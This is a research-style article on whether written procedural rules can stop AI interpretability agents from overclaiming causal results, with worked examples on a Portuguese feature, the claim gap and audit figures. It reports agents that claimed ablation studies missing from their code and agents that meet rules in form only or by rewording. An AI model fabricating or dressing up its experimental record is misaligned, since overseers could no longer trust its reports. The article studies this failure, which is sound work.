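# Can Procedural Rules Stop AI Research Agents from Overclaiming Interpretability Results?

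## Interpretability agents, causal claims and procedural rules

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and output. AI systems now do some of this research. An *interpretability agent* is a language model that plans experiments on a network's internals, runs them with tools, and reports what the internals do.

In such reports, an agent is prone to claim that part of the network produces a behaviour when the experiment showed only that this part is active whenever a certain kind of text appears. *Overclaiming* is stating a conclusion stronger than the reported evidence supports, and *correlational overreach* is overclaiming that presents an association as a cause or a mechanism. Human researchers make the same error, and other sciences have tried to curb it with written procedural rules, such as checklists, protocols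 and analysis plans that researchers fix before they see the data. Developers can give an agent the same sorts of rules and test whether its claims improve.

### What interpretability researchers measure

A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer until the last layer predicts the next token. These intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. Anyone with full access to the model can read all of them, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so examining neurons one by one explains little. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions in activation space that they take to represent a concept, such as Portuguese or refusal.

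Calling something a "feature" can imply a causal claim. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define a feature as a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a purely geometric definition, under which further evidence is needed to establish what the direction means. The geometric definition is safer for judging an agent's report, because under the other one an agent that calls something a feature has already claimed that it is causally relevant.

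The usual tool for finding features in bulk is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a few active features out of many. In its standard form, training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $h$ is the activations, $z$ is the list of feature strengths, $D$ rebuilds the activations from those strengths, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using many features at once. Nothing in the formula mentions what a feature means or what the model does with it. The labels come afterwards, usually from a language model that reads the texts on which a feature was most active.

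A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher fits to a model's activations to predict a label, such as the language of a sentence. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Joshi and colleagues cite the example of BERT, an early Google language model. Probes could identify parts of speech from its activations with more than 97% accuracy, yet removing the information that such probes exploit barely worsened the model's predictions.

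SAEs and probes only observe a model's internal activity, whereas an *intervention* deliberately changes it and measures the effect on the output. *Ablation* removes a feature or component, for instance by setting it to zero. *Activation patching* copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checks whether the output changes to match the first prompt. *Steering* adds a feature's direction to the activations at a chosen strength while the model generates text.

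### From question to report

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe an end-to-end system called InterpAgent. A user asks in plain language for, say, features related to Spanish. One half of the system runs groups of prompts through the model and records how strongly each SAE feature responds. It then keeps the features that are more active in one group than in the rest, using a rank test corrected for the huge number of comparisons. This search is deliberately broad. For the Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese together), it returned 2,453 candidates, and a language model judge kept 18 of them.

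The other half tries to explain a candidate feature. It writes competing descriptions of the feature. To test a description, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the description is right and 12 matched controls that should not. It then measures the feature's activation on these texts and revises the description. One feature was labelled as being about technology and troubleshooting until refinement showed that it responded to informal French. When the stronger language models ran this process, a revised description ranked above the first one for roughly 80% of features.

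But those rankings are based on seven scores, all of which measure how well a description matches the texts on which the feature is active. Steering is optional and by default does not count towards the ranking. So an agent can go through several rounds of hypothesis and test, with controls and effect sizes, and still produce only correlational evidence. A report of that process will make the evidence look much more experimental than it is.

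Agents of this kind date from 2023. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built more than 2,000 small functions to stand in for parts of a network. They knew how each function worked, so they could check an agent's description of it. The agent could only choose inputs and see outputs. Gordon (2024), in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, gives an example from this work at MIT. An agent tries "tree", "happiness" and "car" on an artificial neuron, sees a response to "car", tests planes and boats, and concludes that the neuron responds to road transportation. The correct answer is ground transportation, which would include trains. The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Rott Shaham attributed this to agents sampling too little in the regions where a function behaved irregularly.

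A year later, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) applied MAIA to real vision networks in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. MAIA could retrieve the images that most activated a neuron, generate new ones and edit them, for example by putting antelope horns on a horse. Its descriptions often predicted a neuron's behaviour about as well as those of human experts. It still needed human steering to avoid "confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small sample sizes". To counter confirmation bias, its designers let MAIA pass images to a new instance of the underlying model that had no access to the earlier experiments.

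MAIA had to fit each experiment into one prescribed function. Its successor SAIA, described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), writes free-form code over several steps. By the end of 2025, a specialised system was no longer necessary. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on work in progress, Tan (2025) observed that general coding agents such as Claude Code would look for a circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour) if simply told to. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses a MAIA agent, limited to 25 rounds, to label visual concepts.

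For Tan, the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. His team found agents that reported ablation studies absent from their code, and others whose "causal validation" used checks that were not causal. Reporting an ablation that was never run is fabrication, which is worse than overclaiming, but someone who reads only the report cannot tell the two apart.

### The causal ladder and the claim gap

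To say how far a claim outruns its evidence one needs a scale. Joshi and colleagues take theirs from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *causal ladder* ranks questions by the strength of evidence they need. With $x$ for a prompt, $h$ for an activation inside the model and $y$ for the output, the rungs are:

- Association (rung 1): does knowing $h$ help to predict $y$? In symbols, $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. Probes and records of feature activity answer questions of this sort.
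- Intervention (rung 2): what happens to $y$ if an experimenter sets $h$ to some value $\tilde{h}$? This is $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, and ablation, patching and steering address it.
- Counterfactual (rung 3): for one particular prompt $x_0$ that has already produced its output, what would the output have been had $h$ been $\tilde{h}$? This is $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$.

Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. For example, if a feature and a behaviour are correlated, the feature may cause the behaviour, or something earlier in the network may cause both.

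The *claim gap* turns this into a number:

$$\text{gap} = \max(0,\ \text{claim rung} - \text{method rung})$$

Joshi and colleagues assign the method a rung based on what the researchers did, and the claim a rung based on its verb. "Correlates with" and "is decodable from" are on rung 1, and "causally affects" and "mediates" are on rung 2. "Encodes", "represents", "controls" and "the circuit" are on rung 3, because they suggest that the model really works this way and that no other explanation would work. Probing is a rung 1 method, so using it to claim that "the model encodes X" leaves a gap of 2. Roughly half of the published claims they sampled had a gap.

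The measure's main weakness is its reliance on verbs. A researcher may well write "encodes" as shorthand for "is decodable from", and Joshi and colleagues treat the word inconsistently. Their coding scheme puts "encodes" on rung 3, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim of association. Hedging doesn't change the score either, since "may encode" is on the same rung as "encodes". The gap is best read as a measure of what a reader could take from the sentence, which may differ from what its author believed.

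### One feature and three experiments

Suppose someone asks an agent how a language model handles Portuguese. An SAE produces a feature, F, that is active on nearly all of 100 Portuguese sentences and almost none of 100 English ones. The agent then steers the model with F, and later compares F with alternatives. The numbers are invented, but the wordings show what claims each experiment can support.

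| What the agent has done | What it may write | An overclaim | Claim gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | "In this sample F is active on Portuguese sentences and rarely on English ones." | "F represents Portuguese." | 2 |
| Steered with F | "Adding F at this strength made Portuguese continuations more frequent on these 50 prompts." | "F controls which language the model writes." | 1 |
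| Tested rival features and languages | "Of 20 features tested, F had the largest effect on Portuguese, and it had little effect on Spanish." | "F is the model's Portuguese mechanism." | 1 |

After the first experiment, the agent could also overclaim in a way that the claim gap misses. "F is active only on Portuguese" is a claim of association drawn from an associational method, so its gap is zero. It is still an overclaim, because the agent never showed the model any Spanish, the obvious alternative to test. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) compares the two languages layer by layer. In the second layer, about 61% of the Spanish items were closer to the centre of the Portuguese group than to the centre of their own, and by the fifth layer none were. A feature from an early layer might therefore respond to Romance languages in general, and a test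 against English alone would not reveal this. The gap measures the kind of evidence an agent has, but not how much it has or which comparisons are missing.

Steering gets the agent to rung 2, but the agent still has to say exactly what changed. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando steered Google's small open model Gemma 2 with a feature connected to Spanish. Without steering, the model continued "Hello, my name is" with Michael, a student at the University of Iowa. With steering, it continued with Carlos, who was off to study in Costa Rica, but it still wrote in English. An instruction-tuned version of the model did use some Spanish words when steered, and it recommended Spain for a holiday instead of Italy. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe the feature as Spanish or Hispanic language and cultural cues, which fits these results better than "the Spanish feature" would. Steering with F might likewise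 add mentions of Lisbon and Brazilian surnames without changing the language of the text.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) warns that an SAE trained only on English data gives brittle language directions, which may activate features tied to English without isolating the target language. Steering strongly along F shows that F can change the output, but not whether the model relies on F when it processes Portuguese normally.

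Ablation provides more direct evidence on that. *LangFIR* (2026) reports a test on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in which ablating the top two language-specific features per layer raised the model's prediction error selectively for the target language, with Portuguese among the languages tested. This is good rung 2 evidence about pairs of features, but it doesn't show whether ablating either feature alone would be enough. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that removing several of a language's features together had more effect than removing one, which suggests that multiple features contribute to how the model processes a language.

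That is why the agent has to test rivals, and why "the Portuguese mechanism" is an overclaim even then. The comparison leaves the agent on rung 2. It rules out some alternative explanations, and readers can see how many if the report names the 20 features tested. Showing that F is *necessary*, or that nothing else in the network could take its place, requires further work, and Joshi and colleagues insist that a successful intervention establishes neither.

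They are equally strict about rung 3. To claim that the model would have continued a particular sentence in English without F, they require a structural model that states what stays fixed while F changes, and ordinary patching does not supply one. This requirement is debatable, because a language model is a program, and one can hold its random choices constant and rerun the same prompt with F switched off. That seems to give a counterfactual answer for one prompt and one exactly specified edit. But most readers would take the claim to mean that switching off F removed only *Portuguese*, and the rerun cannot rule out that it removed other things too.

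### Why the wording matters for safety

A mistaken claim about a language feature matters little, but the same methods and verbs are used in work on deception and refusal, where a report may help someone decide whether a model is safe to use. Barez and colleagues call false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of the field. They imagine a team that reports "we found no deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computations, when the circuit is in the other 70%. They also imagine a team that checks the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and declares the model safer, although features with harmless labels were producing the deception. They recommend stating the scope in the claim itself: no deception circuit *among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores*, meaning those that a preliminary measure ranked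 as most influential.

An agent's causal claims can also lead directly to changes in a model. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from January 2026, Barez proposes a system in which a doctor objects to a diagnosis and an agent finds the internal features responsible, then permanently alters the model. The plan includes a check for side effects, but if the agent has picked out a feature that merely accompanies the error, it edits the wrong part of the model, and the edited model is used for every later patient.

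In one safety demonstration, InterpAgent found a direction related to explosives and pushed it strongly negative. The model then refused less on a safety-sensitive prompt but still refused an unrelated illicit request. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando write that this is consistent with the direction contributing to the refusal circuit, which is about as much as one target prompt can support. A summary for a safety team could easily shorten this to "the agent found the refusal mechanism". Such overstatements are harder to catch at scale, and with a cheap model the system explains 1,000 features for about six dollars, far more features than anyone will check by hand.

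### Four kinds of procedural rule

A *procedural rule* is an instruction about how to investigate or report, not what to conclude. Rules for agents come in four kinds, and the Portuguese feature can illustrate each.

*Advice on method* specifies which experiments the agent should run and how: "When you find a feature that is active on Portuguese, steer with it and ablate it before you describe its role." Working systems contain such advice. For example, the agent prompt in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an instruction, partly in capitals, to run patching experiments after the first observations. Advice can also encourage poor method. The prompt in *AnyBottle*, written for models with short memories, recommends small experiments of one to three prompts or edits at a time, which is in tension with the warning about small samples that came with the original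 MAIA.

A *disclosure checklist* specifies what the report must contain: "List the languages you compared, the interventions you ran and the rival features you did not test." Joshi and colleagues propose such a checklist for authors.

A *plan fixed in advance*, or *preregistration*, records hypotheses and analyses before anyone sees the results. For example, a plan written before the ablation might state that F will count as specific to Portuguese only if the model's error rises at least twice as much on Portuguese as on Spanish.

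An *enforced check* is a test outside the agent's control that a claim or stage must pass before work can continue. For example, a script rejects any report with the claim that F affects the output unless the logs contain a completed steering or ablation run on F.

Advice, checklists and plans are *advisory rules* when the agent only reads them and its developers trust it to comply. Any of them can be the basis for an enforced check if someone builds a test for compliance.

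A rule can succeed in one respect and fail in another. An agent told to disclose untested rival explanations may comply by adding a line saying that it did not test Spanish. It may change "represents" to "is active on", which makes the claim fit the evidence without improving the evidence. Or it may go back and run the Spanish sentences, which is the only one of the three responses that adds to what is known about F. A count of unsupported claims cannot distinguish rewording the claim from running the test. The count will also fall if the agent makes fewer claims of every kind, including sound ones, which is called *claim suppression*.

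## What a written rule can and cannot do in principle

Two position papers from 2026 propose written rules for causal claims about a network's internals. Joshi and colleagues offer a seven-item checklist. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu propose five disclosure requirements and want the main machine learning conferences to adopt them. Both papers address human authors, but a developer could paste either set of rules into an agent's prompt.

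### The checklist and the disclosure protocol

Suppose an agent has steered a model with the Portuguese feature F and drafted the sentence "F controls which language the model writes." It could fill in the checklist like this:

1. *What was measured:* the change in the share of Portuguese continuations when F is added at one strength.
2. *Rung of the method:* intervention.
3. *Rung of the claim:* counterfactual, because of the verb "controls".
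4. *Does the method reach the claim's rung?* No, so the agent must either strengthen the method or weaken the claim.
5. *Alternatives not ruled out:* F may respond to Romance languages in general, or to names and places from Portugal and Brazil.
6. *What was varied to test robustness:* the wording of the prompts, but not the steering strength.
7. *Scope:* these 50 prompts and this model, not longer texts or other models.

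Only item 4 can require the agent to do more work. The agent can complete the others with any honest answer, including "nothing" for item 6.

Item 2 also has a loophole. The checklist gives activation patching as an example of interventional evidence and "interchange interventions" as an example of counterfactual evidence, but Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that these are two names for the same kind of experiment. Joshi and colleagues themselves argue in an appendix that interchange interventions fall short of counterfactual evidence. An agent that took the examples literally could patch F, call the experiment an interchange intervention and keep the word "controls".

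Lin and Liu's protocol is about *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which a measured effect would establish the claimed mechanism. Their slogan is "validation is not identification": an experiment can come out exactly as the researcher hoped without singling out the mechanism that the researcher had in mind. They require authors to:

- state in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or one of association;
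- name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, each with reasons and evidence;
- give for each core assumption a test, a sensitivity analysis or a statement of what finding would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

For F, the agent would declare a causal claim and name steering as its strategy. It would then have to list at least two assumptions that, according to Lin and Liu, steering does not test. One is that the SAE has found the model's own units rather than one of many possible ways to divide its activity. The other is that F does not break down into smaller features. Both are open to doubt, since Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. The agent could train an SAE of another size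 and look for F there. If F had no counterpart, the steering result would still hold, but the agent would have much less reason to call F the model's unit for Portuguese.

The protocol requires more thought than the checklist, but not necessarily more experiments. An agent could meet all five requirements without running anything new, because stating what would count against an assumption is enough. It could also avoid most of the requirements by claiming only associations, which Lin and Liu accept.

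### Two ways to close a claim gap

An agent can close a claim gap by weakening the claim or strengthening the evidence. If it has only recorded activations, changing "F represents Portuguese" to "F is active on the Portuguese sentences in this sample" reduces the gap from 2 to 0 with one edit. Steering with F takes more work and reduces the gap only to 1, because "represents" is still on rung 3. To justify that verb by experiment alone, the agent would need something like a proof that no other structure performs the same function.

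An agent can satisfy item 4 of the checklist by rewording its claim or by running the experiment the claim needs, and the gap score doesn't distinguish between them. A rule that tells an agent to match its verbs to its methods therefore ensures only the rewording. Rewording still has some value because someone deciding whether to edit the model will know that nobody has intervened on F, though they won't know any more about F itself.

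A rule about method, such as "steer with F and ablate it before you describe its role", can lead to a better experiment, but it doesn't stop the agent from calling F "the Portuguese mechanism" in the write-up when the results don't support that claim.

### Four points of failure

A rule can fail at four points between the instruction and a better-founded claim.

| Where the rule fails | What happens with F | What the data would show |
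|---|---|---|
| The agent does not follow it | Told to steer and ablate, the agent only records activations | The required runs are missing from the logs, or the required fields from the report |
| The agent complies in form only | Under "alternatives not ruled out" it writes "other features may matter" | Every field is full, but the answers hardly differ between features and the claims are as strong as before |
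| The evidence does not support the claim | It patches F successfully, by a route that the model does not normally use | Logs and wording pass, but the claims fail a new control, or prove false where the right answer is known |
| Claim suppression | It says nothing about F's role | Unsupported claims become rarer, and so do supported ones |

Researchers have to read agents' logs rather than their reports to measure whether they follow a rule, since Tan's team found agents reporting ablations that were absent from their code. If few agents in a trial followed the rule, a finding of no improvement provides little evidence about what the rule would do if they had followed it.

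Lin and Liu foresee that disclosure sections could become performative boilerplate, and they want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones. The risk is probably greater with agents, which can write plausible boilerplate for any experiment with almost no effort. One could test for boilerplate by shuffling the disclosures from several reports and asking readers to match each one to its report. If the readers cannot, the disclosures contain little about the specific experiments.

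A sincere disclosure can also omit the choice that mattered. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, discuss agents that help infer causal graphs from observational data. Such an agent might lower a statistical threshold until a hidden variable appears, then explain the variable fluently. Zheng and colleagues want the software to record agents' suggestions, users' decisions and algorithms' outputs separately, so that readers can trace each part of the result to its source.

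### When a successful intervention misleads

A failure is hardest to detect when the agent runs the required experiment, gets the hoped-for result and describes it with appropriate verbs, but the result does not mean what it seems to mean. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

Suppose a model's internal state is three numbers, $h = (h_1, h_2, h_3)$, and its output is $g(h) = h_2 + h_3$. Input A produces the state $(2, 0, 1)$ and input B produces $(0, 0, 0)$, so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first number differs between the two inputs but does not affect the output. The second could change the output but is zero for both inputs. Only the third causes the difference in output.

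Now an experimenter patches from A into B, but only along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$h'_B = h_B + v v^{\top}(h_A - h_B) = (1, 1, 0), \qquad g(h'_B) = 1$$

The patched output equals A's output, although $h_3$ has not changed. The patch took the difference in $h_1$, which does not affect the model's output, and wrote part of it into $h_2$, which had been dormant.

If A is a Portuguese prompt, B is an English one and $g$ is the tendency to continue in Portuguese, then a feature along $v$ would be active on the Portuguese prompt, inactive on the English one and effective when patched. An agent could truthfully report all of this, but it would be wrong to add that the model uses this feature to produce Portuguese. Checking the logs only for a successful patch would not catch that error. Patching the three numbers one at a time would catch it, because the first or second alone gives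 an output of 0, while the third alone gives 1.

The argument goes back to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), which suggested a similar test that removes the part of the direction with no downstream effect and checks whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues disputed the paper's interpretation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts their reply, which argued, among other things, that an explanation found this way can still be used to predict and control the model. This is a good defence of a steering tool, but it only weakly supports a claim about how the unmodified model works.

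Tanyel and Ayvaz found a related problem with methods that learn which direction to patch. On one benchmark, patching the learned direction typically had two to three times the effect of patching the whole state, which looks like evidence that the method has isolated the concept especially well. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. In the three-number example, patching the whole state raises the output by 1, but their formula gives about 2.08 for the most effective single direction. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it aimed for the effect the network itself produces instead of rewarding ever larger effects. An agent told to report the feature with the largest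 effect would select for this excess.

Standard controls can also miss the problem. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) set 12 selected neurons to zero in a small Qwen model that was answering questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference, and the effect carried over to new questions. The ablation, random control and held-out test all gave the expected results. However, the 12 neurons had nearly the same values on every question, and swapping in their values from other capital questions barely affected the answer. The model depended on a near-constant signal from these neurons, and Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about specific capitals such as Paris.

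Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested a stronger claim that researchers often make, that a particular attention head carries a particular operation. Attention heads move information between token positions. Quirke looked for heads involved in tasks such as adding and subtracting clock times. In one Qwen model, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on time arithmetic and by at most 0.486 on other tasks. A probe could read the type of task from the heads' activations. Restoring the leading head's original activation at the prompt repaired 82% of the ablation damage.

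If that head carried "addition", then moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation. The patch was moving general context from one prompt to the other, not the operation. An agent that followed a rule requiring ablation, probing and repair would have got good results from all three and still reached a false conclusion.

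None of the heads Quirke tested passed all four tests. But the full transfer test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and another component might perform the operation.

### Why several circuits can pass the same test

Even when an intervention works through the model's normal route, more than one explanation may fit the result. Méloux and colleagues call an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. Often the evidence only narrows the candidates to an *equivalence class*, a set of explanations that the available experiments cannot distinguish. Meeting the standard then shows only that an explanation belongs to that set.

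Méloux and colleagues tested how large such a set can be by training a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had on average 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000.

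Many different circuits can pass the circuit test because it checks only the output, and networks usually have spare capacity. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the output, a circuit containing the first, the second, or both will pass. Ablating one may have no effect because the other is still there, so a component that the model uses can fail a test of necessity.

Yavuz found the same problem outside toy networks, in language models with one to two billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, one of which leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Patching 12 neurons with their values from the first step made the models prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In the Qwen model, four neurons were enough. Among the questions where patching all 12 changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons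 in common could each change it for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Yavuz tested only subsets of these 12 neurons, so there may well be more alternatives elsewhere in the models.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the reverse problem. When researchers build circuits from whole components, largely the same components appear in the circuits for unrelated tasks. Ablating them does more damage than ablating a random set of the same size, so they pass the usual test, but this result provides little information about how the model solves any one task.

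Stricter statistics do not settle which of several candidate circuits is the right one. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides confidence intervals that remain valid however often a researcher looks at the results and whenever they stop, so an agent bound by such a rule could not gain by ending a run at a lucky moment. Asiaee applied the method to five circuits for the same task in GPT-2 Small, with between 3 and 13 attention heads each, and certified that each restored at least 95% of the behaviour on average. The certificates cannot show which of the five is "the" circuit, and Asiaee says plainly that the method addresses estimation, not identification.

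The certificates also depend on how severe the interventions are, so an agent that is free to choose the severity can choose one that makes its result look better. For example, one simplified version of an image classifier agreed with the original 98% of the time when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 56% of the time when the chance was 50%.

Weaker wording is often the right remedy for a claim of uniqueness, because a feasible experiment can usually support only "a circuit that produces this behaviour". That is enough for someone who wants to steer a model and can use any circuit that works, but a safety team that disables a circuit for deception needs to know whether there is another one.

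### Fewer unsupported claims, or just fewer claims

To illustrate claim suppression, suppose an agent examines a set of features without any rule and makes 100 claims, of which 60 are true and supported by its experiments and 40 are unsupported. The agent then repeats the work under each of two hypothetical rules.

| | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Unsupported share | Supported findings kept |
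|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60 | 40 | 40% | 100% |
| Rule A | 20 | 5 | 20% | 33% |
| Rule B | 48 | 12 | 20% | 80% |

Both rules halve the unsupported share, but Rule A discards 40 true findings and Rule B discards 12. To see why the share misses this, let $S$ and $U$ be the numbers of supported and unsupported claims without a rule. Let $a$ be the fraction of supported claims that survive the rule, and $b$ the fraction of unsupported claims that survive. The unsupported share under the rule is

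$$u = \frac{bU}{aS + bU} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{a}{b} \cdot \frac{S}{U}}$$

Only the ratio $a/b$ matters. It is 8/3 for both rules, although $a$ is 1/3 for Rule A and 4/5 for Rule B. A rule could let through almost nothing and still have an excellent share, so a fair test has to report two quantities:

$$u = \frac{U'}{S' + U'} \qquad \text{and} \qquad k = \frac{S'}{S}$$

where $S'$ and $U'$ are the counts under the rule. The first is the unsupported share and the second is the fraction of supported findings kept. A bare count of unsupported claims is worse than either. An agent that deleted seven of every eight claims at random would also get from 40 unsupported claims down to 5, with the share still at 40%.

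Which rule is better depends on how much harm unsupported claims do and how much good supported findings do. Compared with Rule A, Rule B yields 28 more supported findings and 7 more unsupported claims, so Rule A is preferable only if one unsupported claim does more harm than four supported findings do good. That could be true of a report used to decide whether to release a model, but it is unlikely for a list of leads that other researchers will check.

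Rewording can distort both numbers. If the agent changed all 40 unsupported claims from "represents" to "is active on", and its recordings supported the new wording, it would have 100 supported claims. The share of unsupported claims would fall to zero and $k$ would rise to 167% without any new experiments. To prevent this, a test should calculate $k$ separately for each rung, so that new claims of association cannot offset lost causal findings.

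### The case for rules

Many of the traps described above have a known remedy that fits into one sentence. An agent can patch the parts of a direction separately, replace activations with values from other prompts as well as with zeros, and compare a learned direction with the whole state. Lamsiyah and colleagues give another for SAEs. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so an experimenter who edits a feature and then inserts the reconstruction also changes everything the SAE failed to capture. The remedy is to add only the difference that the edit makes,

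$$h' = h + D(z') - D(z)$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the feature strengths before and after the edit. An agent that does not know this may blame F for damage done by the SAE. Specialists learned these lessons over several years, and putting them into a prompt costs next to nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues do warn that controls should suit the claim and not form an "undifferentiated checklist". A good rule would therefore tell the agent which claims need which controls.

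Rules also make omissions visible. A reader may not notice that a report never mentions Spanish, but an empty field for "languages compared" is hard to miss. Lin and Liu give the example of a well-known 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues on a circuit in GPT-2. The paper did not state the assumption that patching leaves parallel routes inactive, and Makelov and colleagues later showed how such an assumption can fail. Under the protocol, reviewers could have asked about the assumption before publication. Reviewers rarely have such a statement, since none of the 30 papers in Lin and Liu's larger audit appeared to have a section on identification assumptions.

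Finally, a rule gives reviewers something definite to check, even if the agent's compliance is poor. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers express every claim in the same terms (components, connections, interventions and measured outcomes) and publish it in a form that software can read and recompute. Work that skips the minimum practices, even for good technical reasons, would carry the label "largely uncertain". A software-readable format suits agents particularly well, because they can produce records for thousands of features, more than any human reviewer could read. Lin and Liu point to economics as a precedent. Economists still argue about whether their studies identify causes, but because they conventionally state their assumptions, they can argue about specific ones.

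## How often interpretability papers and agents overclaim

To judge whether a rule reduces overclaiming, we need to know how common overclaiming is without the rule, and nobody has a good figure for that. Researchers have audited the wording and assumptions of published papers and have rerun or scored agents' work, but most of the main numbers they report measure something slightly different from claiming more than correlational evidence supports.

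### Claims worded above their evidence

The closest thing to a direct count is a pilot study in which Joshi and colleagues applied the claim gap to 186 claims from 50 papers published or posted from 2021 to 2026. The researchers chose the papers, which include conference papers, workshop papers and preprints, to cover the main methods, so they are not a random sample of the field.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did the first round of coding under human supervision. It read each paper in full, copied the claims word for word, and used a codebook to place both the method and the wording of each claim on the causal ladder. If a paper used both probing and patching, the model compared each claim with the method that directly supported it.

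Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 (53.5%) had wording above the rung of their method, 76 (41.1%) by one rung and 23 (12.4%) by two. Claims from the same paper tend to resemble each other, so Joshi and colleagues resampled whole papers to estimate the uncertainty, which gave a 95% interval of about 44–63% for the overall share.

The gap rate was about the same in abstracts (53.3%), where there is little room for qualifications, as elsewhere (52.9%). It varied more by type of paper, averaging 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers. The applied papers mostly reported how well a tool worked (for example, that "probes fail to generalise") and had little need for verbs like "computes" and "represents".

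These figures cover every kind of gap, not only correlational overreach. A two-rung gap means that purely observational evidence was described in rung 3 wording. About 36 of the 185 claims rested on observation alone, and 23 of those had a two-rung gap. The pilot therefore puts correlational overreach at between 12% and 19% of claims, depending on how many of the other 13 had a one-rung gap. The remaining gaps come from authors overstating the results of real interventions, usually by presenting a patching or ablation result as "the circuit". A rule that only stopped agents from reporting associations as causes would leave most of the gaps in place. It would, however, apply where authors overclaim most, since nearly two thirds of the claims based on observation alone used rung 3 wording.

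### A rate that depends on the annotator

Joshi and colleagues tested how much their result depends on judgment calls. In 12 of the 99 claims, the gap came only from a conventional verb or from the word "the", which may just be how authors refer to the circuit they found. Excusing those 12 lowers the rate to 47%. They also ignored hedges such as "may encode", but this matters less because the annotator noted an explicit hedge in only 3 of the 99 claims.

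They also had seven language models classify the same 186 claims with the same codebook. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the rung of the method but 0.56 for the rung of the wording, below the threshold of 0.6 they had set in advance. All seven models agreed on the rung of the wording for only 34% of the claims.

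| Annotator and procedure | Claims with a gap |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, interactive session with human oversight | 53.5% |
| The same annotations, with conventional phrases excused | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one fixed prompt per claim | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek V3, fixed prompt (the lowest of the seven) | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.2, fixed prompt | 50.5% |
| Mistral Large, fixed prompt (the highest of the seven) | 65.6% |

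The spread between annotators is 31 percentage points, wider than the sampling interval of about 19, so coding more papers would not make the rate much more certain. Agreement about what the words mean would help more, since the codebook and the authors' checklist differ even on "encodes". Human checking offers some reassurance. Of 43 claims the team compared with the original papers, 84% needed no correction, and most of the errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared. But the models all learned from the same literature, so their agreement may just reflect habits common in that literature.

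Joshi and colleagues warn that the rate measures wording and should not be cited as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. One paper they used to calibrate the coding claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm that a network had learned. Its wording was one or two rungs too high, yet several groups have replicated its findings. Conversely, Quirke's attention head passed three tests but did not carry the operation it seemed to carry.

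### Assumptions that papers leave out

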